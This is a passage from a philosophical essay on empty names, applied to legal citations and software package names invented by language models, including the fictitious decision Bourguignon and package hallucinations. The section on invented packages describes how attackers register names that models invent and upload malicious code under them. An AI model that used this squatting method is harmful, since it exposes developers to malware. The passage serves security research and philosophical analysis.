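Empty names are hardest to explain for Millians, who follow John Stuart Mill in holding that a name doesn't describe its bearer. In the modern form of this view, which Braun (2005) states in *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names*, the content of a name is its bearer, so the proposition that George W. Bush is human has Bush himself as a part. The view fits well with Kripke's causal theory, but it leaves "*Bourguignon*" with no content.

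Braun's solution is that sentences with empty names express gappy propositions, which have an empty place where the bearer should be. In the notation that Walters takes from Braun, with NEG for negation, the contents are:

| Sentence | Content |
|---|---|
| "*Bourguignon* held that H" | ⟨{ }, held that H⟩ |
| "*Bourguignon* does not exist" | ⟨⟨{ }, exists⟩, NEG⟩ |

Braun adopts the rule of negative free logic, so he counts as false the proposition that *Bourguignon* held that H, and as true the proposition that *Bourguignon* does not exist. The judge's search can be an attempt to make a gappy proposition true. Some other defenders of gappy propositions think the simple ones have no truth value, because there is nothing for the predicate to describe.

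Braun's *Research*, a page summarizing his papers, adds that the content of "Vulcan" varies with the speaker. The name was empty when Le Verrier used it. Some philosophers use it both as an empty name and as a name for the mythical planet, and in most people's usage it is indeterminate. By analogy, "*Bourguignon*" was empty in Lee's brief because she meant to cite a real decision. A law professor who includes *Bourguignon* in a list of notorious fabrications may be using the name for the fabrication.

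Other philosophers deny that a structure with a gap is a proposition. Mousavian (2020), in *Gappy Propositions?*, argues that such structures don't represent anything. Hodgson (2025), in *Russellians should have a no proposition view of empty names*, uses internal negation, which denies a predicate of a subject instead of denying a whole sentence. "*Bourguignon* held that H" and its internal negation can't both be true, but they might both be false. Hodgson argues from this and standard Russellian assumptions about truth that neither sentence can have a truth value if the name is empty, and concludes that neither expresses a proposition.

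Braun would say that both are false. The dispute is then about whether everything that isn't true is false. Nathan Salmon objects that a chair is neither true nor false. Braun can answer that a chair is not a proposition, but this helps only if a gappy structure is a proposition, which Mousavian and Hodgson deny.

If Hodgson is right, "*Bourguignon* does not exist" and "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" can't be true either, because they also contain the empty name. Hodgson proposes that such sentences seem meaningful because people's judgments of meaningfulness track grammar, but that doesn't explain why they seem true. In *Are Empty Names All the Same?*, Sambrotta defends a similar position, that empty names are not really names or any other kind of interpretable expression, and acknowledges further difficulties when sentences containing them occur inside longer ones. For example, "Lee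 believed that *Bourguignon* held that H" contains such a sentence, and it may well have been true.

Kripke also denies that sentences with empty names express propositions, but for a different reason. He argues that if a sentence expresses a proposition, we must be able to say whether that proposition would be true in any given possible situation. Charles Darwin might have become a detective and had all of Holmes's adventures, but he would not have been Holmes. Similarly, suppose two workers named Bourguignon had each won an appeal against the same employer in 2014, on the point Lee needed. Nothing would make one of those decisions, rather than the other, the one ChatGPT cited. Kripke says his account of fiction also applies to mistakes, so it covers Lee's.

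He still thought that people are right to say "Holmes does not exist", but admitted, "I wish I knew exactly what to say." He tentatively answered that they are denying that there is any true proposition of a certain kind. People can do this without knowing what such a proposition would be. Lewis Carroll never explains in "Jabberwocky" what a bandersnatch is, but we can be sure that there are none in Dubuque. A librarian who has read every page of volume 114 can say that, whatever *Bourguignon* may be, it isn't in there. "*Bourguignon* does not exist" would extend this denial to everywhere. Yablo objects that there is also no true proposition that Holmes fails to exist, but nobody takes this as a reason to deny that he fails to exist.

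In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that understanding an ordinary name requires thinking of its bearer, and that people have only the illusion of a thought if there is no bearer. Evans found this view in Frege's remarks about "mock thoughts", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Frege gives empty names senses even in those remarks. Evans made an exception for names introduced by description, such as "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. The judges' use of "*Bourguignon*" resembles the use of such a name, because all they knew about the decision came from the brief. Evans could therefore allow that "*Bourguignon* held that H" expressed a false thought when the judges considered it. He explained denying that something exists as stepping outside a pretence that it is real.

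### *Bourguignon* and *Varghese*

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. If a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says, "*Bourguignon*" and "*Varghese*" both contribute nothing.

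On Braun's account, therefore, "*Bourguignon* held that H" expresses the same proposition as "*Varghese* held that H", and "*Bourguignon* does not exist" expresses the same proposition as "*Varghese* does not exist". On learning that *Varghese* did not exist, the judge in *Mata* would already have known the proposition that the Second Circuit had to establish about *Bourguignon* months later. This looks absurd, because failing to find *Varghese* among the Eleventh Circuit's decisions does not show whether the Third Department decided *Bourguignon*.

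Spencer's *The Problem of Empty Names and Russellian Plenitude* illustrates the difficulty using the sentences "Ahab is a whaler" and "Holmes is a whaler". They seem to express different propositions, because only the first is true according to *Moby-Dick*. But if neither name has a bearer, nothing in the traditional Millian view could make the propositions different.

Braun accepts that the two sentences express the same proposition and attributes the apparent difference to the different ways people can believe it. Millians also need this idea for ordinary names, since someone can accept that Mark Twain was a novelist but doubt that Samuel Clemens was. Lee could likewise have believed the gappy proposition in a "*Bourguignon*" way and not in a "*Varghese*" way. This reply is consistent, but it places the whole difference in the believer's mind. If a chatbot has no beliefs, its two sentences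 would not differ even in this way until somebody read them.

Spencer's own solution is that two propositions can be distinct even though they have the same parts in the same arrangement, much as a gold statue may be distinct from the lump of gold it consists of. One can write the propositions as

⟨__, held that H⟩₁ and ⟨__, held that H⟩₂

where the subscripts mark the difference but are not parts of the propositions. A sentence expresses one and not the other because of the name's causal chain. The chain for "Ahab" leads back to Herman Melville's writing and the chain for "Holmes" to Arthur Conan Doyle's. Each ends in what Keith Donnellan called a block, a point at which nobody succeeded in naming any particular thing. For "*Bourguignon*", the block would be the point at which ChatGPT produced the name in answer to Lee, and "*Varghese*" has a block in a different conversation. Nothing in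 this definition of a block obviously requires the system that produced the name to have had an intention.

This gives Millians two propositions, but they don't differ in the way that matters to lawyers. Someone who finds out that *Bourguignon* does not exist learns something about the Third Department's decisions, without necessarily learning where the name came from.

Yablo's account explains this better. He allows that "Vulcan exists" and "Holmes exists" may not differ in content, but points out that people draw different conclusions from them. If Vulcan exists, there is a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. If Holmes exists, he lived in the nineteenth century. These conditionals need not be true by definition. Le Verrier could have allowed that Vulcan might be farther out and affect Mercury by antigravity, but he had good reason to doubt this. Someone who learns that Vulcan does not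 exist learns that a conclusion of this kind is false.

In the same way, if *Bourguignon* exists, a New York court decided an injured worker's appeal in 2014, and if *Varghese* exists, a federal court decided a case about an airline in 2019. Different records show that each conclusion is false. Yablo admits that the conditionals vary somewhat from person to person and is unsure how serious a problem this is. The problem is less serious for a citation than for most names, because everyone who reads the citation gets the same title, court and year. This seems to be the best reply available to a Millian. Frege, Russell and Sainsbury do not need one, since on their theories the two names already differ in meaning.

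### Theories that supply an object

Another way to distinguish the names is to give each one an object. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that some objects do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* explains that standard logic cannot express this view because it uses ∃ for both "there is" and "exists". If "there is" and "exists" differ in meaning, "The model cited a case that does not exist" can be read without rewording to mean that there is a case, the model cited it, and it does not exist. "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" needs no rewording either.

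The theory has trouble with the sentence "*Bourguignon* held that H". In its simplest version, an object has whatever features people use to characterize it, so the golden mountain is golden even though it does not exist. A decision that people characterize as having held that H would then have held it, and Lee's fabricated citation would be correct. Russell objected that by the same reasoning an "existing golden mountain" would exist. Later Meinongians restrict the principle to avoid such results. They also need to say which object the model cited, since there would be countless nonexistent decisions called *Bourguignon*, with different judges and different reasoning.

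Kripke explains fictional characters without appealing to nonexistent objects. He holds that Hamlet, considered as a character, is an abstract thing that exists because someone wrote a play, just as a nation exists because of what people do. In a 2023 paper listed in PhilArchive's bibliography *Nonexistent Objects*, Panu Raatikainen reports that Amie Thomasson makes a similar comparison with social entities. He finds the arguments for such entities much less compelling than their defenders do.

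People talk as if there were mythical gods and fabricated decisions. Kripke once told the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that, according to some biblical scholars, there was no such god as Moloch, because "Moloch" was a word for a kind of sacrifice. Frankfurt replied that of course there was no such god, and asked whether Kripke believed in pagan deities. Kripke had meant that there was not even a mythical god of that name. "There is no such decision" has the same ambiguity. It is true of *Bourguignon* if it concerns real decisions and false if it concerns fabricated ones. If someone compiling a list of fabrications misread a lawyer's name as the title of a case, the sentence would be true of that supposed case in both senses.

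Salmon applies the idea to myths and failed scientific theories, including the one that posited Vulcan. *The Philosopher's Stone and Other Mythical Objects* (2015) discusses a puzzle from Peter Geach, in which Hob thinks that a witch has harmed one animal and Nob wonders whether the same witch harmed another. There are no witches, yet the two men seem to have the same one in mind. A mythical witch would give their thoughts a common object, though Braun denies that Geach's sentence can be read that way. Similarly, Lee thought that *Bourguignon* supported her rule, while the judges doubted that the decision existed, and it is natural to say that they disagreed about the same decision.

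If *Bourguignon* is an abstract artefact, "*Bourguignon* held that H" is false, because abstract artefacts don't decide appeals. But "*Bourguignon* does not exist" is also false, because the artefact exists. In *Fictional Creationism and Negative Existentials*, Jeonggyu Lee (2024) defends the artefact view against this objection by appealing to inconsistencies in what ordinary speakers intend to refer to. The view also has trouble explaining the judge's search, because a judge who wanted the artefact would have had nothing left to look for after reading the brief.

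### Whether a model can generate a nonexistent object

Moltmann (2024), in *Nonexistent Objects and Their Semantic and Ontological Dependence on Referential Acts*, argues that there are nonexistent objects, but only where somebody has tried and failed to refer to something, or has pretended to refer. These acts, which she calls quasi-referential, generate nonexistent objects without anyone meaning to create them. A fictional character, by contrast, exists, and depends on an author's intention to produce a work of fiction.

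Moltmann's evidence is how acceptable certain sentences sound. "Mary described a man that does not exist" is fine, but "Mary talked to a man that does not exist" is very odd. "The church mentioned in the guide does not exist" is natural, but "The church in the village does not exist" is strange unless somebody has already mentioned such a church. "Mumu does not exist" is stranger still if nobody has ever used the name. If nonexistent objects were always available to refer to, as they are for Meinong, all these sentences should be equally acceptable. "Cited" behaves like "described", since a court can cite a case that does not exist, but saying that the court reversed such a case would be odd.

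In Moltmann's formal theory, an utterance has a domain of actual things, and each quasi-referential act has a domain of the objects it generates. "*Bourguignon* does not exist" is true if the name stands for an object that earlier quasi-referential acts generated. The object does not really have the features people attribute to it. Moltmann says it "holds" them, meaning that people ascribed them to it, so "*Bourguignon* held that H" is not true in the ordinary sense.

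Searching is different on her account, because people search for something of a certain kind and a real thing can satisfy the search. John, for example, can say of an actual house that it is the one he was looking for. If a clerk had found *Bourguignon*, the judge could have said it was the decision they had been searching for. "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" can therefore be true without our positing a nonexistent object, which avoids the problem the artefact view faces.

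It is doubtful that ChatGPT performed a quasi-referential act. If a model has no intentions, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain, it can't try to refer or pretend to refer, although a reader can pretend that it referred. The first quasi-referential act would then be Lee's. Before she read the answer, there would have been no nonexistent decision to talk about, and "*Bourguignon* does not exist" would have been as odd as "Mumu does not exist".

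This consequence is hard to accept. Suppose a program checks thousands of chatbot answers that nobody has read and reports that 40 of the citations match no case. An engineer who sees only this number can say, "The chatbot cited 40 cases that do not exist", and the sentence sounds acceptable. The engineer has not tried to refer to any of the 40 and doesn't know their names. Either the chatbot performs quasi-referential acts, as Cappelen and Dever would presumably accept in *Going Whole Hog*, or text in the form of a citation is enough to generate the objects.

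The second option suits the example better but requires a change to Moltmann's theory. She holds that two acts concern the same nonexistent object when both are meant to refer to the same thing, which doesn't obviously apply to text that nobody meant. It is simpler to reword the engineer's sentence in Russell's way, as "The chatbot produced 40 citations that no case fits." Then we don't need to ask what generated the missing cases.

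### When the disagreements matter

The table lists each theory's verdicts. "Reworded" means the sentence is true if taken to mean that the model produced a citation that no case fits. Where a theory's author did not discuss such a sentence, the verdict is the most natural extension of the theory.

| Theory | "*Bourguignon* held that H" | "*Bourguignon* does not exist" | "The model cited a case that does not exist" | "The judge searched for *Bourguignon*" |
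|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frege | Neither true nor false | True, as a claim about a concept | True, reworded | True, with the name standing for its sense |
| Russell | False | True | True, reworded | True, if no decision need exist |
| Strawson | Neither, though it can sound false | True, as a comment on the name | True, reworded | True, if searching does not presuppose existence |
| Negative free logic | False | True | True, reworded | False if searching is a simple relation |
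| Sainsbury | False | True | True, reworded | True, if searching is not a simple relation |
| Braun | False | True | True, reworded | True, as an attempt |
| Hodgson | Neither | Neither | True, reworded | Neither |
| Evans | No thought, or false if the name is descriptive | True, as a step outside a pretence | True, reworded | True if the name is descriptive |
| Meinong, simplest version | True | True | True | True |
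| Abstract artefacts | False | False, unless it means "is not a real decision" | True, reworded | True only if the artefact can be what the judge wanted |
| Moltmann | Not true | True, after a quasi-referential act | True, if the model performed such an act | True |

Almost everyone can accept "The model cited a case that does not exist", because the sentence contains no empty name and is easy to reword. So a judge or researcher can truthfully report a fabrication without a theory of empty names.

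The Second Circuit charged that Lee's brief contained a false statement of law. If a false statement has to express a false proposition, then "*Bourguignon* held that H" is not one on the views of Frege, Strawson and Hodgson. But the court can still call the citation false whichever theory is correct, because by citing *Bourguignon* as authority, Lee also represented that a real decision supported her rule. That claim doesn't depend on the name. If no real decision fits the citation, the claim is false even for Meinong, since the decision he would supply does not exist.

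The choice matters to anyone who scores a model's answers as true or false. Suppose a test asks whether *Bourguignon* accepted or rejected H and treats one answer as correct. On Russell's and Braun's theories, both answers are false. On Strawson's and Hodgson's, neither is true or false. On all four theories, the test is wrong to assume that one answer must be right, and a model that replies that there is no such decision should get the credit.

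The dispute between Russell and Braun over content doesn't affect whether the citation is false, but it does affect what Lee believed when she relied on it. Meinong's simplest theory has the more serious consequence that a lawyer could never misstate the holding of an invented case, because describing the decision as having held that H would be enough to make it true that it did.

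## Invented names that gain a bearer or are repeated by others

Some names that a language model makes up seem to have a bearer from the start. Others gain one later, when a programmer or a company makes something to match the name. Some invented works never come into existence but still receive hundreds of citations.

### The novel reference problem

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to play a guessing game in which it had to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 produced the name "Marion Starlight". According to its description, Starlight was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, and played a critical role in the Revolution. Starlight then grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the executions of the Thermidorian Reaction.

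"Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had used that name for him before, the reference can't be derivative, meaning inherited from earlier human writing. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. It threatens the view they defend in the first half of their paper, that models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on meaning without having beliefs or intentions.

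In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a picture with typed characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald don't report running this test, but they think current models could pass it, because earlier studies found that models can draw pictures with code and then refer to parts of them.

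On Kripke's account, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If models have no intentions, a person's intentions might do this job instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and raise an objection to each:

| Whose intentions | How they might give the name a bearer | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers in post-training | Their feedback brings the model into line with human goals | Models without this training could probably play the game well enough |
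| The model's creators | They intend its words to have their usual meanings, as the maker of a thermometer does even for temperatures nobody has thought of | A team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would be equally meaningful |
| The writer of the prompt | The user intends the name to stand for whoever best fits the description | If a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the answer would still refer to Robespierre |
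| The reader | The name means whatever gives readers the most knowledge | A frog might croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, and listeners could learn from it, but the croak would not mean "rain" |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the appeal to readers the most promising of the four. Their objection to appealing to the prompt writer seems the weakest. By their own account, a sentence that a random program produces by luck has no meaning, so the model in their example would be answering a meaningless prompt, and it is not obvious that a name in its answer would refer to anyone. In the actual game, the user comes close to performing a baptism by specifying that the new name will stand for whichever person the model picks.

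But the user can't choose whom the name refers to, and it is uncertain whether GPT-4 did. Lederman and Mahowald had to infer that Starlight was Robespierre, because the prompt included an instruction never to reveal this. If an internal state representing Robespierre guided the whole answer, the name referred to him. If the model produced one plausible detail after another without such a state, the description would have to determine who Starlight was. It might fit more than one person, since Saint-Just and Couthon also belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined with Robespierre in July 1794.

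Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if models have beliefs and intentions, and they count this as some evidence that models do. This reasoning fits interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behavior well. They also have some sympathy for the more modest answer that newly coined names in model output mean nothing, although most of the output is meaningful. This answer preserves the comparison with libraries but requires denying that the story about Starlight is about anyone.

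A real person fits the facts about Starlight, but no known decision fits *Bourguignon*, so there is no reference to explain and the novel reference problem doesn't arise for *Bourguignon*.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical–causal theories* explains that people can introduce a name by perceiving its bearer or by describing it. Le Verrier, the astronomer who posited the planet Vulcan, relied on description twice. In 1846 he used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and suggested that unseen matter closer to the Sun was the cause. Astronomers searched there for Vulcan for decades. In 1915 Einstein used general relativity to explain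 Mercury's motion without Vulcan.

Kripke used Neptune as an example in *Naming and Necessity*, on the assumption that Le Verrier named the planet before anyone had seen it. In fact the name came shortly after Galle's observation, but the simplified version makes the comparison clearer. Suppose Le Verrier had introduced both names in advance:

- "Neptune" names the planet that causes the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.
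- "Vulcan" names the planet that causes the extra motion in Mercury's orbit.

Le Verrier would have had the same kind of intention and the same kind of evidence for both names. "Neptune" would have gained a bearer and "Vulcan" would have remained empty only because of what was in the solar system. Kripke adds that describing Neptune as the planet that disturbed Uranus fixes what the name stands for without becoming its meaning. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years ago, it would still have been Neptune even though it would not have disturbed Uranus.

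A model's description of an invented paper could fix what the title refers to in this way only if the model, or someone using it, were introducing a new name, which citations don't normally do. Suppose a model invents a title and says the paper proves a certain theorem, and someone really did prove that theorem in a paper with another title. If the citation introduced a new name, the invented title would now be a second name for the real paper. In practice, people would say that the model got the title wrong or made the paper up.

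A citation presents its title as one the authors already gave the work, whereas Le Verrier's names were openly new and the prompt for the guessing game asked for a new name. The title is part of the citation's description, so nothing can fit the whole description unless it already has that title. A work that later fit an invented citation would have to get its title from something other than the citation's supposed baptism, such as an author's decision to use it.

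### Invented packages that somebody registers

Some invented names of software packages have later gained a bearer. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers routinely download from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, using a short command that contains the package's name. Models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist. An attacker can then register one of those names, upload malicious code under it, and wait for people to install it on a model's recommendation.

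Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that the same team took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each ten more times. 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs.

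The problem persists in newer models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, used the same prompts with five models in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were of invented packages. The one open model was no worse than the others. Churilov checked the registries that November and found 25 of the 2,282 invented names registered, at least one of them with malware. Churilov still counts these names as invented because no packages had those names when the models produced them.

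In the best-known case, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", which was not on PyPI, so he uploaded an empty package under that name. He also uploaded one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), he reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads of "huggingface-cli" in three months. The installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba also recommended the package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and cautions that it is unclear whether the downloads resulted from generated code.

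It also mentions that a real tool called huggingface-cli already existed, but users had to install it with a different command. The models' advice was therefore more like a corrupted citation than a fabricated source, because the name came from a real tool and only the install command was wrong. After Lanyado's upload, the name could still be traced to that tool, but the command installed his empty package. A description of huggingface-cli could then be true of the tool but false of the package the reader had just installed.

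Other invented package names may also be near misses. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from the name of a registered package. Some of these matches will be coincidences, since PyPI alone has about 857,000 names, so they don't prove that the invented names were failed attempts to name those packages. But an earlier version of the list wrongly included 26 names from correct import statements, because the name used to import a Python package can differ from the name used to install it.

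At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. If text about such a package influenced the model, the name the model suggested may have a bearer that no longer exists, as "Socrates" does, unlike "Vulcan", which never had one.

### Unicorns and later arrivals

Suppose a model describes an invented package as a tool for reading tables, and a month later somebody registers a package with that name that does read tables. Kripke's argument about unicorns suggests that the new package does not make the model's description true.

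Kripke holds that finding animals that matched everything the myth says about unicorns would not by itself show that unicorns exist. The match could be a coincidence, and the myth would be about those animals only if the people who told it had some historical connection with them. Likewise, a real detective whose life happened to match the Sherlock Holmes stories could not win a libel case just by proving the match.

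Kripke adds that if two species with very different internal structures both fitted the myth, nothing in the myth would make either one the unicorn. Similarly, two programmers could register the same invented name, one on PyPI and one on npm, with entirely different code for reading tables. If the model's answer doesn't specify the registry, nothing in the answer makes either package the one the model described.

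Packages differ from unicorns in that the model's output can cause the package to exist. Kripke requires a "real connection" between the myth and the species, and an attacker who gives a package a name copied from a chatbot does create a connection, but in the wrong direction. Uses of a name ordinarily trace back causally to the thing named, but here the package traces back to earlier uses of its name. If a breeder who had read the myth produced a one-horned horse, people might call it a unicorn, but the medieval storytellers would not have been talking about it.

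For most of the 25 registered names in Churilov's study, nobody knows whether the registrant took the name from a model. Some may have done so to attack users or to protect them, while others may have thought of the same name independently. Churilov's list of names that all five models had invented was public by mistake for about six months. In that period, people registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, about 1% in each case. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect of publication.

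Kripke allows an exception for very precise specifications. If a myth described an animal's complete internal structure and perhaps its place on the evolutionary tree, the existence of such a species might make the story true, even if the match were a coincidence. A model could meet this standard for software by printing a package's entire code. If a programmer later published exactly the same code, we could reasonably say the model had described that package. A name and a line about reading tables are not nearly specific enough.

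The exception is less useful for court decisions, because a decision is an act by particular judges as well as a text. Even if ChatGPT had printed a complete opinion in *Bourguignon*, with facts and reasoning, there would have been no decision. If the Third Department later issued an opinion with the same wording, it would have decided a case then, and Lee's 2023 brief would still have cited nothing.

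Unlike a description of a package, the command `pip install` followed by a name tells the computer to download whatever has that name when the command runs. The name serves as an address, like a volume and page number, and what it leads to can change over time. A user who follows an old answer can therefore install an attacker's package, even though the sentence that recommended the name was never about that package.

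The same distinction explains what happened at Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into scores users can play back and edit. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, recounts how the company's error logs began to show screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a simple guitar notation made of typed characters. According to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*, about five to ten of these images arrived each day for a month or two. ChatGPT had been telling people they could hear tablature by importing it into Soundslice, but the site had never supported this. The company decided to build an importer, which had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year.

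"Soundslice can import ASCII tablature" contains no invented name, so it is easier to assess than a sentence about an invented package. If its words have their usual meanings, it was false when ChatGPT first printed it and would be true if ChatGPT printed it now. Building the feature did not make the earlier statement true, but the instructions in that earlier answer now work, because whether instructions work depends on what exists when someone follows them.

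Henry Jackman, whose work Lederman and Mahowald cite as a possible starting point for a new theory of naming, argues that people's later use of a word can help determine what it meant all along. This view is attractive when earlier usage left a question open and the community later settled it. But it might also allow an attacker to change what thousands of old answers were about by uploading a package under an invented name. Jackman could reply that the community would have to accept the new package as the one it had been discussing, and people who had just installed malware presumably would not accept it.

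### Sources that people go on to cite

Long before chatbots, an article that Elsevier had invented to show authors how to format references gathered hundreds of citations. It was "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of a journal of science communications. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg found the reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. Kroonenberg had a former colleague with a similar name, John van de Geer, and a real *Journal of Science Communication* exists, but it began in 2002.

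In October 2017 the Web of Science, a large citation index, listed 398 works citing the phantom reference. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reported more than 500 two years later. A Rutgers University page gives a November 2020 count of 1,180 from Google Scholar, which covers more publications.

Nearly 90% of the 398 works were conference papers. Many conferences gave authors a template that ended with the sample reference, and Harzing concluded that authors had forgotten to delete it. A leftover entry like this is not really a citation, because nobody used it to support anything.

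That doesn't explain every case. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited works that listed the phantom, and eight of those cited it for a statement unrelated to scientific writing. She found the same in eight of the 11 journal articles from 2018 and 2019 that she could read. She guesses that numbered references made the mistake hard to notice and that the publisher's software may have had a bug. In many of these papers the phantom was the first entry in the reference list, so an author who typed the number 1 in the text may have meant a different, real paper. In Kripke's terms, the author would then have referred to that paper, even though the printed number led to the phantom. The hundreds of citations may therefore include very few attempts to refer to "The art of writing a scientific article".

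Tay describes a more recent ghost reference, his term for a citation of a work that does not exist. It had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The researchers listed as its authors had published on related topics but had not written it. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suspects human error, though he notes that these papers appeared in very poor outlets and that their dates might be wrong.

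Citation databases can help such references spread. When Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document, it may create a record from the reference alone, with its own citation count. Such records are useful for real works that are not online, but a researcher who finds one for a ghost reference may take it as proof that the work exists and cite the work too. Chatbots with web search can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, it said the work existed and gave as evidence a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the work as fake.

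What those 43 citations refer to depends on how the ghost reference began. If somebody misremembered the title of a real paper, the later citations trace back to that paper, and all of them may be corrupted citations of it. If somebody merged two papers, the citations may partially denote both, in Field's sense. If a person or a model made the work up, the citations don't trace back to any real paper. The printed reference could be the same in all three cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it which one had occurred.

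### Citing the same nonexistent work

It is natural to say that everyone who cited the phantom article cited the same article. Since no such article exists, something else must make this true. *Speaking of nothing* (Donnellan, 1974) offers a way to explain it using blocks, the points where the histories of empty names end without anybody having named a particular thing. Donnellan proposed that "N does not exist" is true if and only if the history of the name N ends in a block.

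On this account, a child who says "Santa Claus will come tonight" does not express a proposition. Murphy (2014), in *Keith Donnellan on Causal Reference*, notes that Donnellan still counted "According to the legend, Santa Claus will come tonight" as true. Similarly, someone can truthfully report what ChatGPT's answer attributed to *Bourguignon* without claiming that the decision exists.

Blocks also suggest a test for whether two people are citing the same nonexistent work, which is whether their uses of its name lead back to the same block. Citations of the phantom article pass this test because they lead back to whoever made up Elsevier's example. The test still works when the details change. Elsevier later changed the date in its example from 2000 to 2010, and it seems right to call this the same phantom with a new date, although no real article could have been first published in both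 years.

Peter Geach's *Intentional Identity* (1967) shows why such a test is needed. Geach's puzzle about Hob and Nob, who seem to have the same witch in mind although there are no witches, has a close parallel in citations. Suppose Ann thinks that an article supports her theory, and Ben wonders whether it has been retracted. The sentence can be true even if there is no such article, but it is hard to put into logical notation. With Ax for "x is an article", one attempt is

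∃x (Ax ∧ Ann thinks that x supports her theory ∧ Ben wonders whether x has been retracted)

This requires a real article, so it is false. Moving the quantifier into Ann's thought avoids that problem but creates another:

Ann thinks that ∃x (Ax ∧ x supports her theory) ∧ Ben wonders whether x has been retracted

The last x is now outside the quantifier's scope, so nothing connects it with Ann's article. One could instead write that Ben wonders whether the article that supports Ann's theory has been retracted, but Ben may never have heard of Ann or her theory.

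If fabricated works are abstract artefacts, Ann and Ben can be thinking about the same artefact. Donnellan's account can explain their shared thought without this extra object, by tracing both their thoughts back to the same block. If both got the title from Elsevier's template, they have the same article in mind even if they have never heard of each other.

The test is harder to apply to language models, because two people can get the same title from them without any contact with each other. The shared spelling does not settle whether they are using the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether there is one name "Alice" or a separate name for each person called Alice, and the same question arises for two identical invented titles.

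Suppose two users ask the same model for help on different days and both get the same invented package name. If the block is the moment when the model printed the name, there are two blocks and so two nonexistent packages. If the block is in the training that produced the model's weights, there is only one of each. The second answer seems better for the names that came back in all ten of Spracklen's reruns, since the weights almost entirely explain why they appeared. When a model prints a name only once in a thousand attempts, the random draw explains much more, and a second user who got the same name would have got it largely by luck. So whether the two users have the same package in mind may be a matter of degree.

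Different models usually invent different names. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, as Churilov reports, 81% of the invented names came from only one model. Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of newer models by dividing the number of invented names they shared by the number that either had invented. The average was 0.219. The highest figure was for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini:

344 / 1,005 ≈ 0.342

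Churilov suggests two explanations for the 104 names that all five models invented, and they have different consequences for reference. The models may have learned from the same tutorials, in which people called a real package by an informal name. The history of such a name leads back to that package, so there may be no block. Alternatively, the models may have extended the same naming pattern. For example, "@ember/service" is a real part of a larger package called Ember, but it looks like the name of a package people can install separately. Models that follow a pattern like this can produce the same name without a common earlier use of it.

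Cases of independent invention challenge the test. Suppose two astronomers who had never heard of each other both noticed Mercury's extra motion and posited a planet to explain it. They would seem to be looking for the same planet, even if they gave it different names and their uses had no block in common, because both wanted to explain the motion of a real planet, Mercury. So a common block is not always necessary. But two models that extend a naming pattern have no such shared target, so the example doesn't show that the models' packages are the same.

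An attacker can ignore the history of a package's name because a registry compares only spelling, so one malicious package can catch users of all five models. Lawyers can't rely on spelling alone. The Second Circuit's judges and the commentators on *Park v. Kim* are discussing the same nonexistent decision because their uses of "*Bourguignon*" all trace back through Lee's brief to one answer from ChatGPT. If another chatbot independently produced a "Matter of Bourguignon" with a different employer and year, a judge who knew that Lee's case was fabricated would still have to look for the other one.

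## Whether hallucination is falsehood, fiction or bullshit

Engineers would call *Bourguignon* a hallucination whatever the name refers to. But they define "hallucination" in different ways, and under some definitions a true statement can be one. The term also doesn't specify what kind of act, if any, a chatbot performs when it prints a fabricated citation. Philosophers have compared printing one to telling a story, filling a gap in memory, and bullshitting in a technical sense.

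### Three definitions

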